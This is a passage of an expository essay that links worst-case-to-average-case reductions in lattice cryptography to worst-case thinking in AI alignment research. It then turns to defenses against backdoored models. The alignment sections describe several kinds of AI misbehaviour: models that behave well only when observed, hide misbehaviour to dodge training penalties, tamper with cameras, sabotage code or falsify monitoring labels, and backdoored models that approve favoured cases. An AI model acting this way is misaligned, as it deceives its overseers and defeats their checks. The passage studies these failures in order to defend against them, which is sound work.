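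| Scheme | Dimension | Regev's original condition | Tighter analysis | Standard deviation used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 | 768 | 22.1 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| FrodoKEM-640 | 640 | 20.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| FrodoKEM-976 | 976 | 24.9 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | 1,344 | 29.3 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The condition requires wider errors in higher dimensions, but FrodoKEM's errors become narrower. Its designers limited the modulus to 2^16, and the larger versions pack more message bits into each number, which leaves less room for errors. Smart's *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* compared four kinds of scheme with Regev's condition. Only TFHE, a family of schemes for computing on encrypted data, satisfied it.

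ML-KEM couldn't simply adopt wider errors. After decryption, each coefficient contains an error made up mainly of 2 × 768 products of two small random numbers. If those numbers have a standard deviation of 1, the total error has a standard deviation of about 39, well below the decryption limit of q/4, or 832. If they have a standard deviation of 22.1, the total's is about 490 times as large, which is several times the modulus. Even 4.4 would give a total of about 760, and decryption would often fail. A larger modulus would leave room for wider errors, but it would make keys longer and, unless the dimension grew too, make LWE easier.

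Narrow errors do make LWE easier as n grows. In *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, Gao, Han and Hu (2026) studied versions of all seven lattice schemes in the last main round of NIST's competition, including Kyber and FrodoKEM, in which n can grow. For the schemes based on noisy or rounded equations, they assumed errors no larger than a fixed power of log n, which is much smaller than √n for large n. Their algorithm guesses one entry of the secret at a time. A wrong guess makes a certain vector longer by a known amount, and one list of Gaussian samples is enough to compare the lengths for every guess.

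The algorithm takes 2^((1/2 + o(1))n/ln ln n) steps, where the o(1) term vanishes as n grows. If that term were zero, breaking FrodoKEM-640 this way would take about 2^171 steps. Its designers estimate that the best existing attacks take about 2^145. Gao and colleagues say their results do not show any loss of security at the sizes now in use.

### Choosing parameters from known attacks

Since the theorems don't determine secure key sizes, designers estimate how much computation the best attacks would take. The main attacks turn the LWE samples into a lattice problem and run the BKZ algorithm on it. A designer works out how large BKZ's blocks would have to be, then estimates the computation needed to find a shortest vector in a single block. BKZ typically has to process thousands of blocks, so this estimate is too low for the full attack, which leaves a margin for future improvements in attacks.

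For FrodoKEM-640, the blocks would need about 490 dimensions, and processing one would take about 2^138 steps on an ordinary computer. The proof that breaking the encryption solves LWE is tight, unlike the reduction from worst-case lattice problems to LWE. The proof loses only a factor of 16, so Glabush and colleagues put the security of the encryption at 2^134. Their more realistic estimate, which counts repeated blocks and memory use, puts the best attack at about 2^159.

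PQShield (2026) evaluated ML-KEM for CRYPTREC, Japan's programme for assessing ciphers, using the same kind of estimate, and concluded that every version meets or exceeds its intended security level. These estimates cover only known attacks, so a new attack could lower them.

### How FrodoKEM used a reduction

FrodoKEM's designers used attack costs to choose the dimension and a worst-case theorem to guide the choice of errors. In an earlier scheme, published in 2016, they used considerably narrower errors. They widened the errors for FrodoKEM to meet the theorem's conditions, but for efficiency kept them narrower than Regev's full reduction requires.

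Regev's full reduction needs wide errors so that its samples become narrower in each round. FrodoKEM relies only on the classical step that builds a decoder from an LWE solver. Without repeated rounds, the errors only have to be wider than the smoothing parameter of the integers and don't have to grow with √n.

In exchange, the worst-case problem is less standard. The task is to find the lattice point nearest to a given point, using Gaussian samples from the dual lattice. The lattice can be arbitrary, but the samples are random, so the problem is partly worst-case and partly average-case.

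There is reason to think the samples don't help much. Known methods use them as Aharonov and Regev did, to climb to the nearest peak of an estimated function. At the relevant distances, the function is so flat that estimating it well enough takes about e^(4π²σ²) samples, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. That is about 2^446 for FrodoKEM-640 and 2^112 for FrodoKEM-1344, while the reduction supplies only a polynomial number. At ML-KEM's standard deviation of 1, it would be about 2^57.

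This reduction isn't tight either, and Gärtner describes it as mainly a qualitative argument. Regev's full reduction requires dimensions in the thousands, and Gärtner doesn't expect this one to justify much smaller dimensions. It still led to wider errors in the design. The FrodoKEM project's site now lists a 2026 international standard as its specification.

### A proven cipher that broke

Ajtai and Dwork's cipher of 1997 was the first public-key scheme with a worst-case proof. The private key is a random vector u of length at most 1. The points whose inner product with u is a whole number form evenly spaced parallel layers, and the public key is a list of n³ random points very close to these layers, together with a large box. To encrypt a 0, the sender adds up a random subset of the listed points and moves the total into the box, which leaves it close to a layer. To encrypt a 1, the sender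 picks a random point in the box. The receiver takes the inner product of this point with u, and reads a 0 if the result is close to a whole number and a 1 otherwise.

Ajtai and Dwork proved that anyone who can distinguish encrypted zeros from encrypted ones can find the shortest vector in any n-dimensional lattice where every vector up to n^8 times as long is parallel to it.

Nguyen and Stern, in *Cryptanalysis of the Ajtai-Dwork Cryptosystem*, published an attack in 1998 that recovers the private key.

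1. Use LLL to find small whole-number multipliers for which the public points add up to almost zero.
2. Each point's inner product with u is close to an unknown whole number. The same multipliers applied to these numbers must give a total close to zero, and since the total is whole, it is exactly zero.
3. Collect enough of these exact equations to determine the unknown numbers, up to a common sign.
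4. Solve ordinary linear equations for u.

For n = 8, the attack took about three and a half hours on a 1990s workstation. For n = 32, Nguyen and Stern's partial computations suggested that one machine could finish in less than 100 days. At that size, the public key already took 20 megabytes, and each bit of the message became 6,144 bits of ciphertext.

The attack didn't contradict the theorem, because LLL solves the worst-case problem at n = 32. The theorem covers lattices in which any vector within a factor of n^8 of the shortest one's length is parallel to it. At n = 32, n^8 is about a trillion, and LLL guarantees a vector within a factor of about 46,000, so the vector it finds must be parallel to the shortest. This guarantee is enough up to about dimension 110, as with the factor in Ajtai's original theorem. By Nguyen and Stern's formula, a public key in that dimension would take about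 14 gigabytes.

Nguyen and Stern called the theory behind the cipher "a masterpiece" and added a converse to its security theorem. They proved that anyone who can approximate the closest vector problem to within a factor of about n^1.33 can distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1. The cipher's security therefore depends closely on how hard lattice problems are to approximate, and LLL approximates them very well in low dimensions. Their attack worked against keys that were too small, but it did not settle whether the cipher is secure in high dimensions.

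### An unproven cipher that lasted

NTRU, first presented in 1996, has no worst-case proof. Its private key consists of two polynomials, f and g, with small coefficients, and its public key is h = g/f modulo q. The pairs of polynomials (u, v) that satisfy hu = v modulo q form a lattice, and the private pair (f, g) is an unusually short vector in it. Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, calls the design heuristic.

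NTRU has nevertheless lasted for thirty years, and the standards bodies ANSI and IEEE adopted it. The signature scheme FN-DSA, originally called Falcon, has a public key of the same form. However, Glabush and colleagues note that some conventional parameter choices allow special attacks that, for large n, are much faster than attacks on general lattices of the same size.

Researchers later proved that a modified version of NTRU is secure if worst-case problems on ideal lattices are hard for quantum computers. They left the choice of concrete parameters to future work, so their theorem has the same limits at real key sizes as the others.

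### What the proofs are worth

In his survey, Regev presents the worst-case theorem as the most important reason to believe that LWE is hard. He writes that a sceptic can treat every attempt to break LWE as an attempt to find an algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. Peikert makes the stronger claim that worst-case reductions give "a true lower bound on security". Chatterjee and colleagues quote this and call it misleading for readers interested in practical cryptography, who would expect a guarantee about actual keys.

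Chatterjee and colleagues are right about keys of the sizes now in use. Gärtner's cipher needs a dimension about 35 times larger than usual before the theorem implies any useful lower bound, and Ajtai and Dwork's cipher was broken at sizes where its theorem implied no useful bound. A post in the mailing-list thread *ideal-svp attacks?* makes the same criticism of the Ring-LWE theorem, but grants that the theorem could be informative with much larger parameters.

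Micciancio and Regev, whom Gärtner quotes, claimed more modestly that a reduction "assures us that there are no fundamental flaws" in a design, and considered it overly conservative to base parameters on one. Two cases support them, because the theorems' conditions excluded the weak error distributions in both. Regev's theorem had excluded narrow errors six years before Arora and Ge's attack on them. In the other case, some researchers built versions of Ring-LWE that were meant to be breakable. Glabush and colleagues report that the errors in these versions were too narrow for their rings, and so revealed equations with little or no error.

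However, the conditions are stricter than is needed to prevent known attacks. ML-KEM doesn't meet Regev's condition even after the tighter analysis, but it provides only as many samples as there are unknowns, far too few for Arora and Ge's method. Failing the condition is a reason to look for attacks, but it doesn't mean one exists. Chatterjee and colleagues ask whether the tightness gap is a similar warning, and whether there are algorithms for LWE much faster than any for the worst-case problem. Nobody has found such an algorithm for ordinary LWE, but the theorem doesn't rule one out at practical sizes.

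A reduction also can't protect a system if its premise is false. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example from Dan Bernstein. Discrete logarithms in fields with 2^k elements have a tight random self-reduction, but researchers have since broken the logarithms in all of these fields. Logarithms modulo well-chosen large primes have held up against ordinary computers, although no reduction connects different primes. The 2026 quantum algorithm for structured lattices is similar because it also solves worst-case problems.

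NTRU's survival shows that a cipher can be secure without a worst-case proof, but not that such proofs are useless, since many knapsack ciphers also lacked one and were broken. Gärtner doesn't consider the reductions a strong reason to prefer typical LWE schemes to NTRU. This seems right at current key sizes, because confidence in both rests on years of failed attacks. The theorems are more useful for choosing the form of the equations and the distribution of the errors, which is how FrodoKEM's designers used them.

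Larger parameters would provide protection that attack estimates can't. Gärtner points out that a typical LWE cipher could fall to a method unrelated to lattice algorithms, while the cipher with dimension 35,800 is safe unless lattice algorithms improve significantly. For data that must stay secret for decades, Chatterjee and colleagues recommended parameters large enough for the reductions to be meaningful. In 2017 they knew of no protocol, lattice-based or otherwise, that anyone had standardised or deployed with parameters large enough to make up for its tightness gap.

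## What "worst case" means in alignment research

The worst-case assumption in lattice cryptography is only that every efficient algorithm fails on at least one lattice. In alignment research, "worst case" usually describes a demanding standard that a safety method has to meet.

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps until the model scores well on examples. Developers can test the finished model's behaviour, but they have only a limited understanding of what causes it and can't be sure how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

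### Four uses of the phrase

In its most literal use, "worst case" covers every input a deployed model may receive. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one prompt in ten million. A test on 10,000 random prompts has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing, but a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would produce about ten catastrophes a day. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, adds that rare failures can become much more common when the inputs change, as with a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

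Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on this problem in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). Its researchers tried to stop a text-generating system from describing injuries. People used a search tool to find inputs that caused failures, and the researchers added those inputs to the training data. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warned that this kind of robustness might keep lagging behind average ability, since attacks worked even on superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero.

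Testers can't always construct the input that would cause a failure. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed letting them describe a kind of input instead. According to *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, testers may describe "an input that contains X" but not "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass that test.

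The worst case can also cover every strategy an adversary could use. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, imagines ten clever people checking actions a hostile AI system proposes. Even if only a tiny share of all possible actions are harmful, this gives little protection, because the system searches for harmful actions that the reviewers will miss.

Christiano uses "worst case" to cover every way that training could turn out. The same procedure might produce an honest model or one that behaves well only when it is observed, and a method that is safe in the worst case has to work for both.

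In complexity theory, the worst case is the hardest instance of a problem. The table compares the four uses with the lattice theorem.

| Worst case over | Statement | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| inputs | for every input, the model's output is acceptable | Redwood's system never describes an injury | stronger requirement |
| an adversary's strategies | for every strategy, the safeguard holds | ten reviewers catch every harmful action | stronger requirement |
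| outcomes of training | for every model that training could plausibly produce, the method prevents deception | Christiano's search for a training method | stronger requirement |
| instances of a problem | for every efficient algorithm, there exists an instance on which it fails | no efficient algorithm solves SIVP on every lattice | weaker assumption |
| lattices, in Ajtai's theorem | if every efficient algorithm fails on some lattice, every efficient algorithm fails on nearly all random SIS instances | random hash functions resist collisions | weaker assumption |

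The effects differ because "it works every time" is a strong claim and its negation, "it fails at least once", is a weak one. Alignment researchers who adopt a worst-case standard have to show the strong claim about their own method, whereas cryptographers who make a worst-case assumption only have to assume the weak one about the attacker's algorithm.

A statement can also be worst-case in one respect and average-case in another. For example, the security claim for Regev's cipher covers every efficient attacker, but only randomly drawn keys. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* describes a separate body of work that uses "worst-case" to refer to preventing the worst possible outcomes, whatever their cause.

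### Rejecting a method on one plausible story

Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ways of preventing this depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they tend to learn and how that changes as they grow. He wants a training method that works however those facts turn out. It must also be competitive, meaning that developers who use it don't fall far behind those who don't.

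The research alternates between proposing a method and looking for a plausible story in which it fails. One such story is enough to reject the method, even if its events are unlikely.

For example, a developer could train a model to predict what cameras would show if the AI carried out a plan, and have people rate the predicted videos. In Christiano's failure story, the model understands the world better than the raters do. The AI finds a plan that tampers with the cameras, and the faked video looks better than any real outcome could. Christiano thought this failure was likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. He rejected the method because the failure was plausible.

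The next proposal gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. It fails if the model's knowledge of off-camera events comes from a learning process too complex to divide into pieces an assistant could check.

A story must be plausible, which limits how bad the worst case can be. Christiano objected to a later proposal by imagining a model that predicts human behaviour by simulating atoms. Such a model turned out to be impossible, because the computer would have to simulate itself in the same detail. But a coarser simulation caused the same problem for the proposal, so the objection still held. When a story contradicts a known fact about the world, researchers can explicitly assume that fact and discard every story that violates it.

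Christiano expects this approach to be fast, since imagining one way a method could fail is often easier than working out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also test a method on very simple imagined cases, because it has to work in those too. A method that passes these tests might work for future AI systems that nobody can describe yet.

Critics object that real networks don't learn anything as tidy as a simulation of physics or a list of axioms. Christiano replies that complex reasoning will probably include steps like these, and doubts that a method which fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning.

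In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He was this optimistic partly because the failure is so flagrant. By analogy, a careful programmer should be able to ensure that unzipping a malicious file doesn't let it record every keystroke and send the record to a stranger, whatever the facts about compression. He saw no similar reason to think that someone could design a bridge that stands up in the worst case.

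Christiano expected even a successful search to produce, at best, convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than a proof of safety. The same kind of evidence supports the hardness of lattice problems. He thought practical work would eventually need far more investment than theory, and gave even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

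Shlegeris argues that researchers often confuse several reasons for worst-case thinking. He quotes Mary Phuong, who separates them into reasons to expect things to go badly and reasons to work on the cases where they do.

One reason to expect the worst is that an adversary is searching for bad outcomes. Another is that most possible outcomes may be bad even without an adversary. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, doesn't select for harmful models, so the risk depends on how common they are. If half the models it could find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half. Removing half the loopholes achieves very little against an adversary, however. Shlegeris had been mixing up these two arguments until shortly before writing the post. Ryan Greenblatt adds a more general reason for pessimism, that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

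Researchers may work on the worst case even if they don't expect it, because they want a general solution. When cryptographers invented public-key encryption, they assumed that an eavesdropper read every message. They knew this was usually false, but a cipher that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Christiano works on the worst case mainly for this reason.

A researcher may also want to work where effort makes the most difference. Shlegeris suggests that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. On such a curve, if the chance of disaster is p, a little extra progress reduces it in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work reduces the risk about 25 times as much when p is 50%. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore prepare for a world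 that is worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it nearly certain should prepare for a better one. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that the value of the work also depends on how many people already work on each case and how tractable it is.

Finally, when there are many possible problems, at least one can be likely to occur even if each is unlikely. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels training data, but thinks there may be a hundred dangers about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 63%.

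These reasons lead to different answers to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. Someone worried about an adversary can reply that the adversary will seek out such scenarios, while someone who wants a general solution can agree that the scenario is unlikely and work on it anyway.

### ARC's approach in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still described its method on its website in Christiano's terms, saying it was unsatisfied with any algorithm that had a plausible failure story. It acknowledged that this approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* also lists the worst case as ARC's target.

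Technical work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) combines worst-case and average-case goals. In 2025 ARC concentrated on estimating how often a network would do something catastrophic, more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, all three hold for one in 10^18. Random testing would need about 10^18 runs to measure this, while separately estimating how often each condition holds would need about three million.

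The matching sampling principle, the conjecture behind this work, states that for every setting of a network's parameters, some explanation of the network's structure lets an algorithm answer questions about the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The explanation can be no longer than roughly the parameters themselves, and the algorithm must deduce its answers from the structure. The principle is worst-case over networks but average-case over questions, because the algorithm only has to be accurate on average over randomly chosen questions. A second version covers every training procedure but averages over the random choices made during training.

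*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an algorithm that beats sampling on average over networks with random parameters. Trained networks aren't random, so ARC plans to describe each one as a typical draw from some other distribution. The account calls this an attempt to turn worst-case instances into average-case ones, and acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

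Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer learns nothing from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs show. If a neural network were scrambled this way, no analysis of its finished parameters could explain it. ARC therefore plans to watch a network's structure form during training, which limits its worst case to networks whose training it can observe.

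Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and called ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He believed that almost every computational phenomenon has an explanation, but saw a less than even chance that finding one is tractable for neural networks. Christiano now justified the search for a replacement by estimating how likely existing methods were to fail, whereas in 2021 one plausible failure had been enough to reject a method.

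### Studying the failures of existing models

A comment on *My research methodology* defines typical-case alignment as an approach in which researchers look hard for ways their method could fail, and are satisfied if failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome.

Much of the research at the large AI companies starts from failures in existing models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a collection of transcripts that exploit blind spots in AI monitors. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists similar work at Google DeepMind, including tests of whether models can act stealthily and training that makes them less prone to flattery.

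One reason for working this way is to keep the problem tractable. A commenter on Shlegeris's post, whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions, expects most such assumptions to make the alignment problem impossible. In machine learning, this impossibility can often be proved. For example, an opponent who knows a fixed rule for predicting coin flips can choose the flips so that every prediction is wrong. The commenter also expected that Redwood couldn't make language models fully robust with the techniques available, and that even a fairly restricted attacker would succeed unless the models lost much of their accuracy. He still supported the project because researchers would learn something from the attempt.

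Experiments on real models also let researchers check whether a fix for an observed failure worked, and can show them that an idea they rely on is mistaken. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for instance, gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out concepts inside a network, after the tool did poorly on practical tasks. Christiano agrees that experiments may reveal problems, or helpful facts, that nobody would have thought of through theory alone.

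Even when a worst-case solution exists, its generality can make it less useful. For example, the safest model in the worst case might be one that refuses every request. The commenter thinks it is better to rely on assumptions that experiments support, and expects many of them to hold up to human-level AI.

The main objection is that fixes for observed failures may stop working as models become more capable. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but a model might learn to avoid the penalty by hiding the behaviour. Christiano argues that recent evidence has made this more likely. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* is more pessimistic and thinks no deployed technique has a chance of scaling further. The commenter's evidence is that recent cybersecurity incidents occurred at roughly similar rates in all models, although developers had invested very different amounts in alignment.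 Christiano still estimates a 70–80% chance that existing methods could work in principle, although developers might apply them badly.

### When good average performance is enough

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano also describes a setting in which a model doesn't need to behave well on every input. He calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much. Developers can then let the model make mistakes, collect data on them and retrain it before the damage adds up. This requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people.

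The formal version considers a sequence of T decisions. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the future if the model outputs y at step t and an aligned model makes every later decision. Let ρ be the most that any single output can change this value, and let k be the number of steps before the model can be retrained on new data. The goal is to lose at most O(ρk√T) in total compared with an aligned model.

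If ρ and k are both 1 and we ignore the constant hidden by O, the permitted loss is 100 over 10,000 decisions and 1,000 over a million, so the average loss per decision falls from 1% of ρ to 0.1%.

Average performance is enough because the loss from using the actual model instead of an aligned one depends only on the decisions that actually arise. We can calculate this loss by starting with the aligned model making all the decisions and handing them over to the actual model one at a time. If the aligned model would output y*_t at step t and the actual model outputs y_t, the loss at that step is U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t), and the total loss is the sum over all steps. Developers therefore don't have to search for a rare input that might cause a failure years later.

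Learning theory guarantees a bound of this form when the error minimized in training is a convex function of the parameters, roughly a bowl with a single lowest region. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, so Christiano relies on a heuristic argument that they will behave similarly.

The low-stakes setting removes the worst case over inputs but not over outcomes of training, and Christiano still looks for failure stories in it. Developers still need a good measure of whether each decision was right, because without one the world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. The setting also excludes any single decision that could destroy everything of value, since ρ would then be so large that the bound would allow a total loss.

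### What each approach gives up

A worst-case researcher looks for a method that works for every plausible outcome of training, while a typical-case researcher looks for one that works for the outcomes judged likely. The first kind of method would also work for the likely outcomes, so if both kinds existed and were equally practical, everyone would choose the first. The researchers disagree about which kind to look for while neither exists and there are few researchers and little time.

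Worst-case researchers give up methods that depend on helpful facts about real networks, even if those facts are true. A small change to training that made nearly every model honest would still fail the worst-case standard if there were one plausible exception. These researchers also give up much of the feedback from experiments, and may spend years looking for a method that doesn't exist.

Researchers who plan for the typical case are unprotected if they are wrong about what is likely. Tests on today's models give only indirect evidence about more capable ones, and if models learn to hide misbehaviour, test results could improve while the danger grows. By the time researchers discovered that their methods had stopped working, they might have only months or years to find new ones. Christiano now thinks the large majority of alignment work should go towards scientific understanding, with a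 small share for fundamentally new methods such as ARC's.

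## Does the lattice result remove the tension between worst-case and typical-case research?

Alignment researchers usually treat worst-case and typical-case assumptions as alternatives, but Ajtai's theorem connects the two. One could therefore argue that the researchers' disagreement is unnecessary.

1. Lattice cryptography assumes only worst-case hardness.
2. From that assumption it obtains security for typical keys, drawn at random.
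3. A proof can therefore link worst-case claims to typical-case ones.
4. Worst-case research in alignment may therefore serve the typical case too, so researchers don't have to choose.

No alignment researcher seems to have published the argument in this form. The closest comparison is probably in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, which borrows Impagliazzo's method of listing possible worlds to describe people's uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Unlike the argument above, that comparison doesn't depend on any theorem about lattices.

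### An assumption that can fail

The first premise describes the theorems correctly, but a worst-case assumption can still be false. The 2026 quantum algorithm for structured lattices showed that cryptographers had assumed too much about one family of lattices. An alignment proof that covered every model training could plausibly produce would similarly fail if training produced a model nobody had thought plausible.

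A defender of the argument can reply that a proof at least limits the doubt to one precise statement. When the assumption about structured lattices failed, cryptographers could tell that Regev's theorem for plain LWE didn't depend on it. The blog post *A perspective on AI safety*, written from a cryptographic point of view, similarly suggests taking stable observations about large AI models, such as the regular way performance improves with size, and stating them as explicit average-case or worst-case assumptions.

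Explicit assumptions would make safety arguments easier to check, but the evidence for them would be weaker than the evidence for lattice assumptions. GapSVP is the same problem today as it was in 1996, so thirty years of failed attacks are evidence that it is hard, whereas an observation about this year's AI models may not hold for next year's.

### Who chooses the inputs

The second premise depends on the designer's control over key generation. A computer draws each key from the distribution in the theorem, and nobody else can influence the choice. If an attacker could choose the table in a SIS instance, they could include a column of zeros, which would make the problem trivial. The theorem would still be true, but it would no longer show that the scheme is secure.

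Developers have no such control over the inputs to a deployed AI system. Users choose them, some users are hostile, and the world changes after training. A proof about random inputs from a fixed distribution therefore doesn't cover the inputs that matter most.

The best reply is that the designer still controls some randomness. *Can noise have power?*, a reprinted debate about randomised algorithms, includes a similar defence of worst-case analysis. Theorists prepare for the worst input because they don't presume to know how the environment chooses inputs, not because they think it is hostile. But they assume the environment can't predict the random bits they generate. Self-correction relies on this assumption. It recovers the right answer for any input from a program that is right on most inputs. An attacker may choose the input, but the corrector chooses the random queries it sends to the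 program.

Average and worst-case performance are also nearly the same under the universal distribution, which gives more probability to strings that short programs can produce. *Take over my project*, a call for collaborators on the theory of agents, cites this result. The worst input of a given length always has a short description, namely "the input of this length on which the algorithm does worst". Its share of the probability therefore doesn't shrink as inputs get longer, and the average can't be better than that share of the worst case. Developers can't use this distribution as a practical test, because nobody can compute it exactly and the worst input's share may be tiny.

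### Whether the link needs lattices

The third premise is true of lattices, but that doesn't imply a similar link elsewhere. Ajtai's reduction works because adding lattice vectors gives another lattice vector, and because Gaussian noise hides which lattice the reduction started from. Nobody knows a comparable operation for most problems. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2005) gives the evidence described earlier that reductions with fixed queries can't provide such a link for NP-complete problems.

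Ilango and Lombardi (2025) argue in *Cryptography meets worst-case complexity* that obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it computes, can serve as a general-purpose worst-case to average-case reduction. This challenges the claim that such reductions require special algebra. They combine obfuscation with worst-case assumptions beyond P ≠ NP to obtain various forms of cryptography.

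This would make the link less dependent on lattices, but it would require assuming that strong obfuscation exists. It also wouldn't help much with alignment, because it would again produce a problem that is hard on average.

### Hardness and success

The fourth premise is the weakest, because cryptographers want to prove that the solver in a reduction must fail, while alignment researchers usually need it to succeed. The solver is the attacker in cryptography, but in alignment it is usually the developer's own system.

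Ajtai's theorem doesn't remove the tension between worst-case and typical-case research. A safety method that worked in every case would work in typical cases without any reduction. If researchers never found such a method, the theorem would give them no reason to think their partial results were useful.

Computational hardness can sometimes help a developer. Suppose a company mixes secret tests into a model's ordinary work and wants the model to be unable to distinguish the two. The model is then in the attacker's position. To prove that it can't distinguish them, the company would have to show that recognising a test is at least as hard as some problem believed to be intractable. But realistic tests have no obvious structure that would allow such a proof, and a single careless detail could reveal that an input is a test.

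Worst-case research may also have a practical advantage. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* says that worst-case assumptions are often much easier to reason about than realistic ones, and that average-case theorems often come much later. Another commenter replies that this probably depends on the field. In fields where the first commenter is right, worst-case work is a sensible place to start, even if no reduction connects it to the average case.

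Cryptographers use a reduction to argue that a solver for random instances can't exist. A developer, however, may already have such a solver, in the form of a model that behaves well on average, and could try to use a reduction to make it behave well everywhere. If this works, typical-case research would serve the worst case, which is the reverse of what the fourth premise claims.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

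A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on particular inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses self-correction to neutralise backdoors. In its example, a tax authority buys a model that screens returns for fraud. The model is correct on 90% of returns, but its developer has secretly made it approve returns from favoured people. The authority can measure the model's average accuracy with a modest random sample, but the sample won't reveal who the favoured people are.

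The method removes the backdoor without looking for it. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their definition of security requires the corrected model to be essentially the same whichever model the developer supplied, as long as the supplied model was accurate enough on average, so the developer can't hide anything in the corrected model.

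They prove this for three classes of model.

The corrector works only if the correct answer is close to a linear function of n numbers, plus a constant, for almost all inputs, and the inputs are uniformly distributed over a known convex region. Suppose the correct function is x + 2y and we need its value at (2, 3), where the model may be corrupt. The corrector draws two other points on a line through (2, 3), say (4, 4) and (8, 6), and the model returns 12 and 20. If one step is the distance from (2, 3) to (4, 4), then (8, 6) is two steps beyond (4, 4), so the answer rises by 4 per step. Going back one step from (4, 4) gives 12 − 4 = 8, which is the correct value at (2, 3).

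The corrector repeats this with new points and takes the median, so occasional corrupt answers do no harm. Each point, taken on its own, must be uniformly distributed over the region, because the model's accuracy is guaranteed only for such points. Drawing the second point uniformly along the line wouldn't work, because in a 100-dimensional ball only about one random point in 38,000 lies in the inner 90% of the radius, while 90% of the points drawn uniformly along a radius would.

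Random points therefore tend to be far from the input in question, and extrapolating from them magnifies small errors. If the model had returned 12.1 and 19.9 in the example, the result would have been 8.2. In n dimensions, the proof allows for errors to grow by a factor of 20n. For n = 100, most of the model's answers must be within 1/2,000 of the right values for the result to be within 1. If the noise in the correct labels is not malicious, a refined method reduces the growth to about n^0.9 and ensures that the developer can't push the average answer for any input up or down.

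For a polynomial of degree d, the corrector needs d + 1 points on the line, as in Lipton's method for the permanent. The error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants. With n = 100 and d = 3, that factor is 729 million, so the model's ordinary answers would have to be extremely precise.

**Fourier-heavy functions** take n bits as input and include small decision trees. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is +1 if the number of ones in a chosen set of positions is even and −1 if it is odd. A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least some threshold τ in absolute value.

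Suppose τ is 0.3. If the mean squared error of the supplied model is at most 0.0025, and the correct labels are equally close to a Fourier-heavy function, every weight in the model is within 0.1 of the true one. Every parity that belongs in the function then has a weight of at least 0.2, and every other parity at most 0.1. An efficient algorithm by Goldreich and Leonid Levin separates the two groups, so the developer can't add or remove a parity. The defender then estimates the weights again from fresh data, so the new model contains nothing the developer chose.

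For linear functions and polynomials, the guarantee covers every input, including one the attacker picked. Except with negligible probability, the corrected model's answer is close to a value that the attacker can't influence. That value is accurate on average but may be wrong for an unusual input. If nearly all tax returns followed a linear rule and one rare kind should be treated differently, the corrected model would still apply the linear rule to that kind.

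The defender also has to know that the inputs and the correct answers are of a suitable kind. An earlier theorem of Vitaly Feldman shows that a defender who must handle every possible distribution gains essentially nothing by querying the suspect model, and might as well train a new one from random examples. The same is true when the correct function has no structure, because its values on some inputs then give no information about its values on others. Nobody has shown that good behaviour by a language model is close to a low-degree polynomial, or that the model's inputs are uniform over a known region.

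### Recognising the trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game in which a defender has a complete description of a model and must decide whether a particular input activates a backdoor.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a known class.
2. Chance picks an input from that distribution as the trigger.
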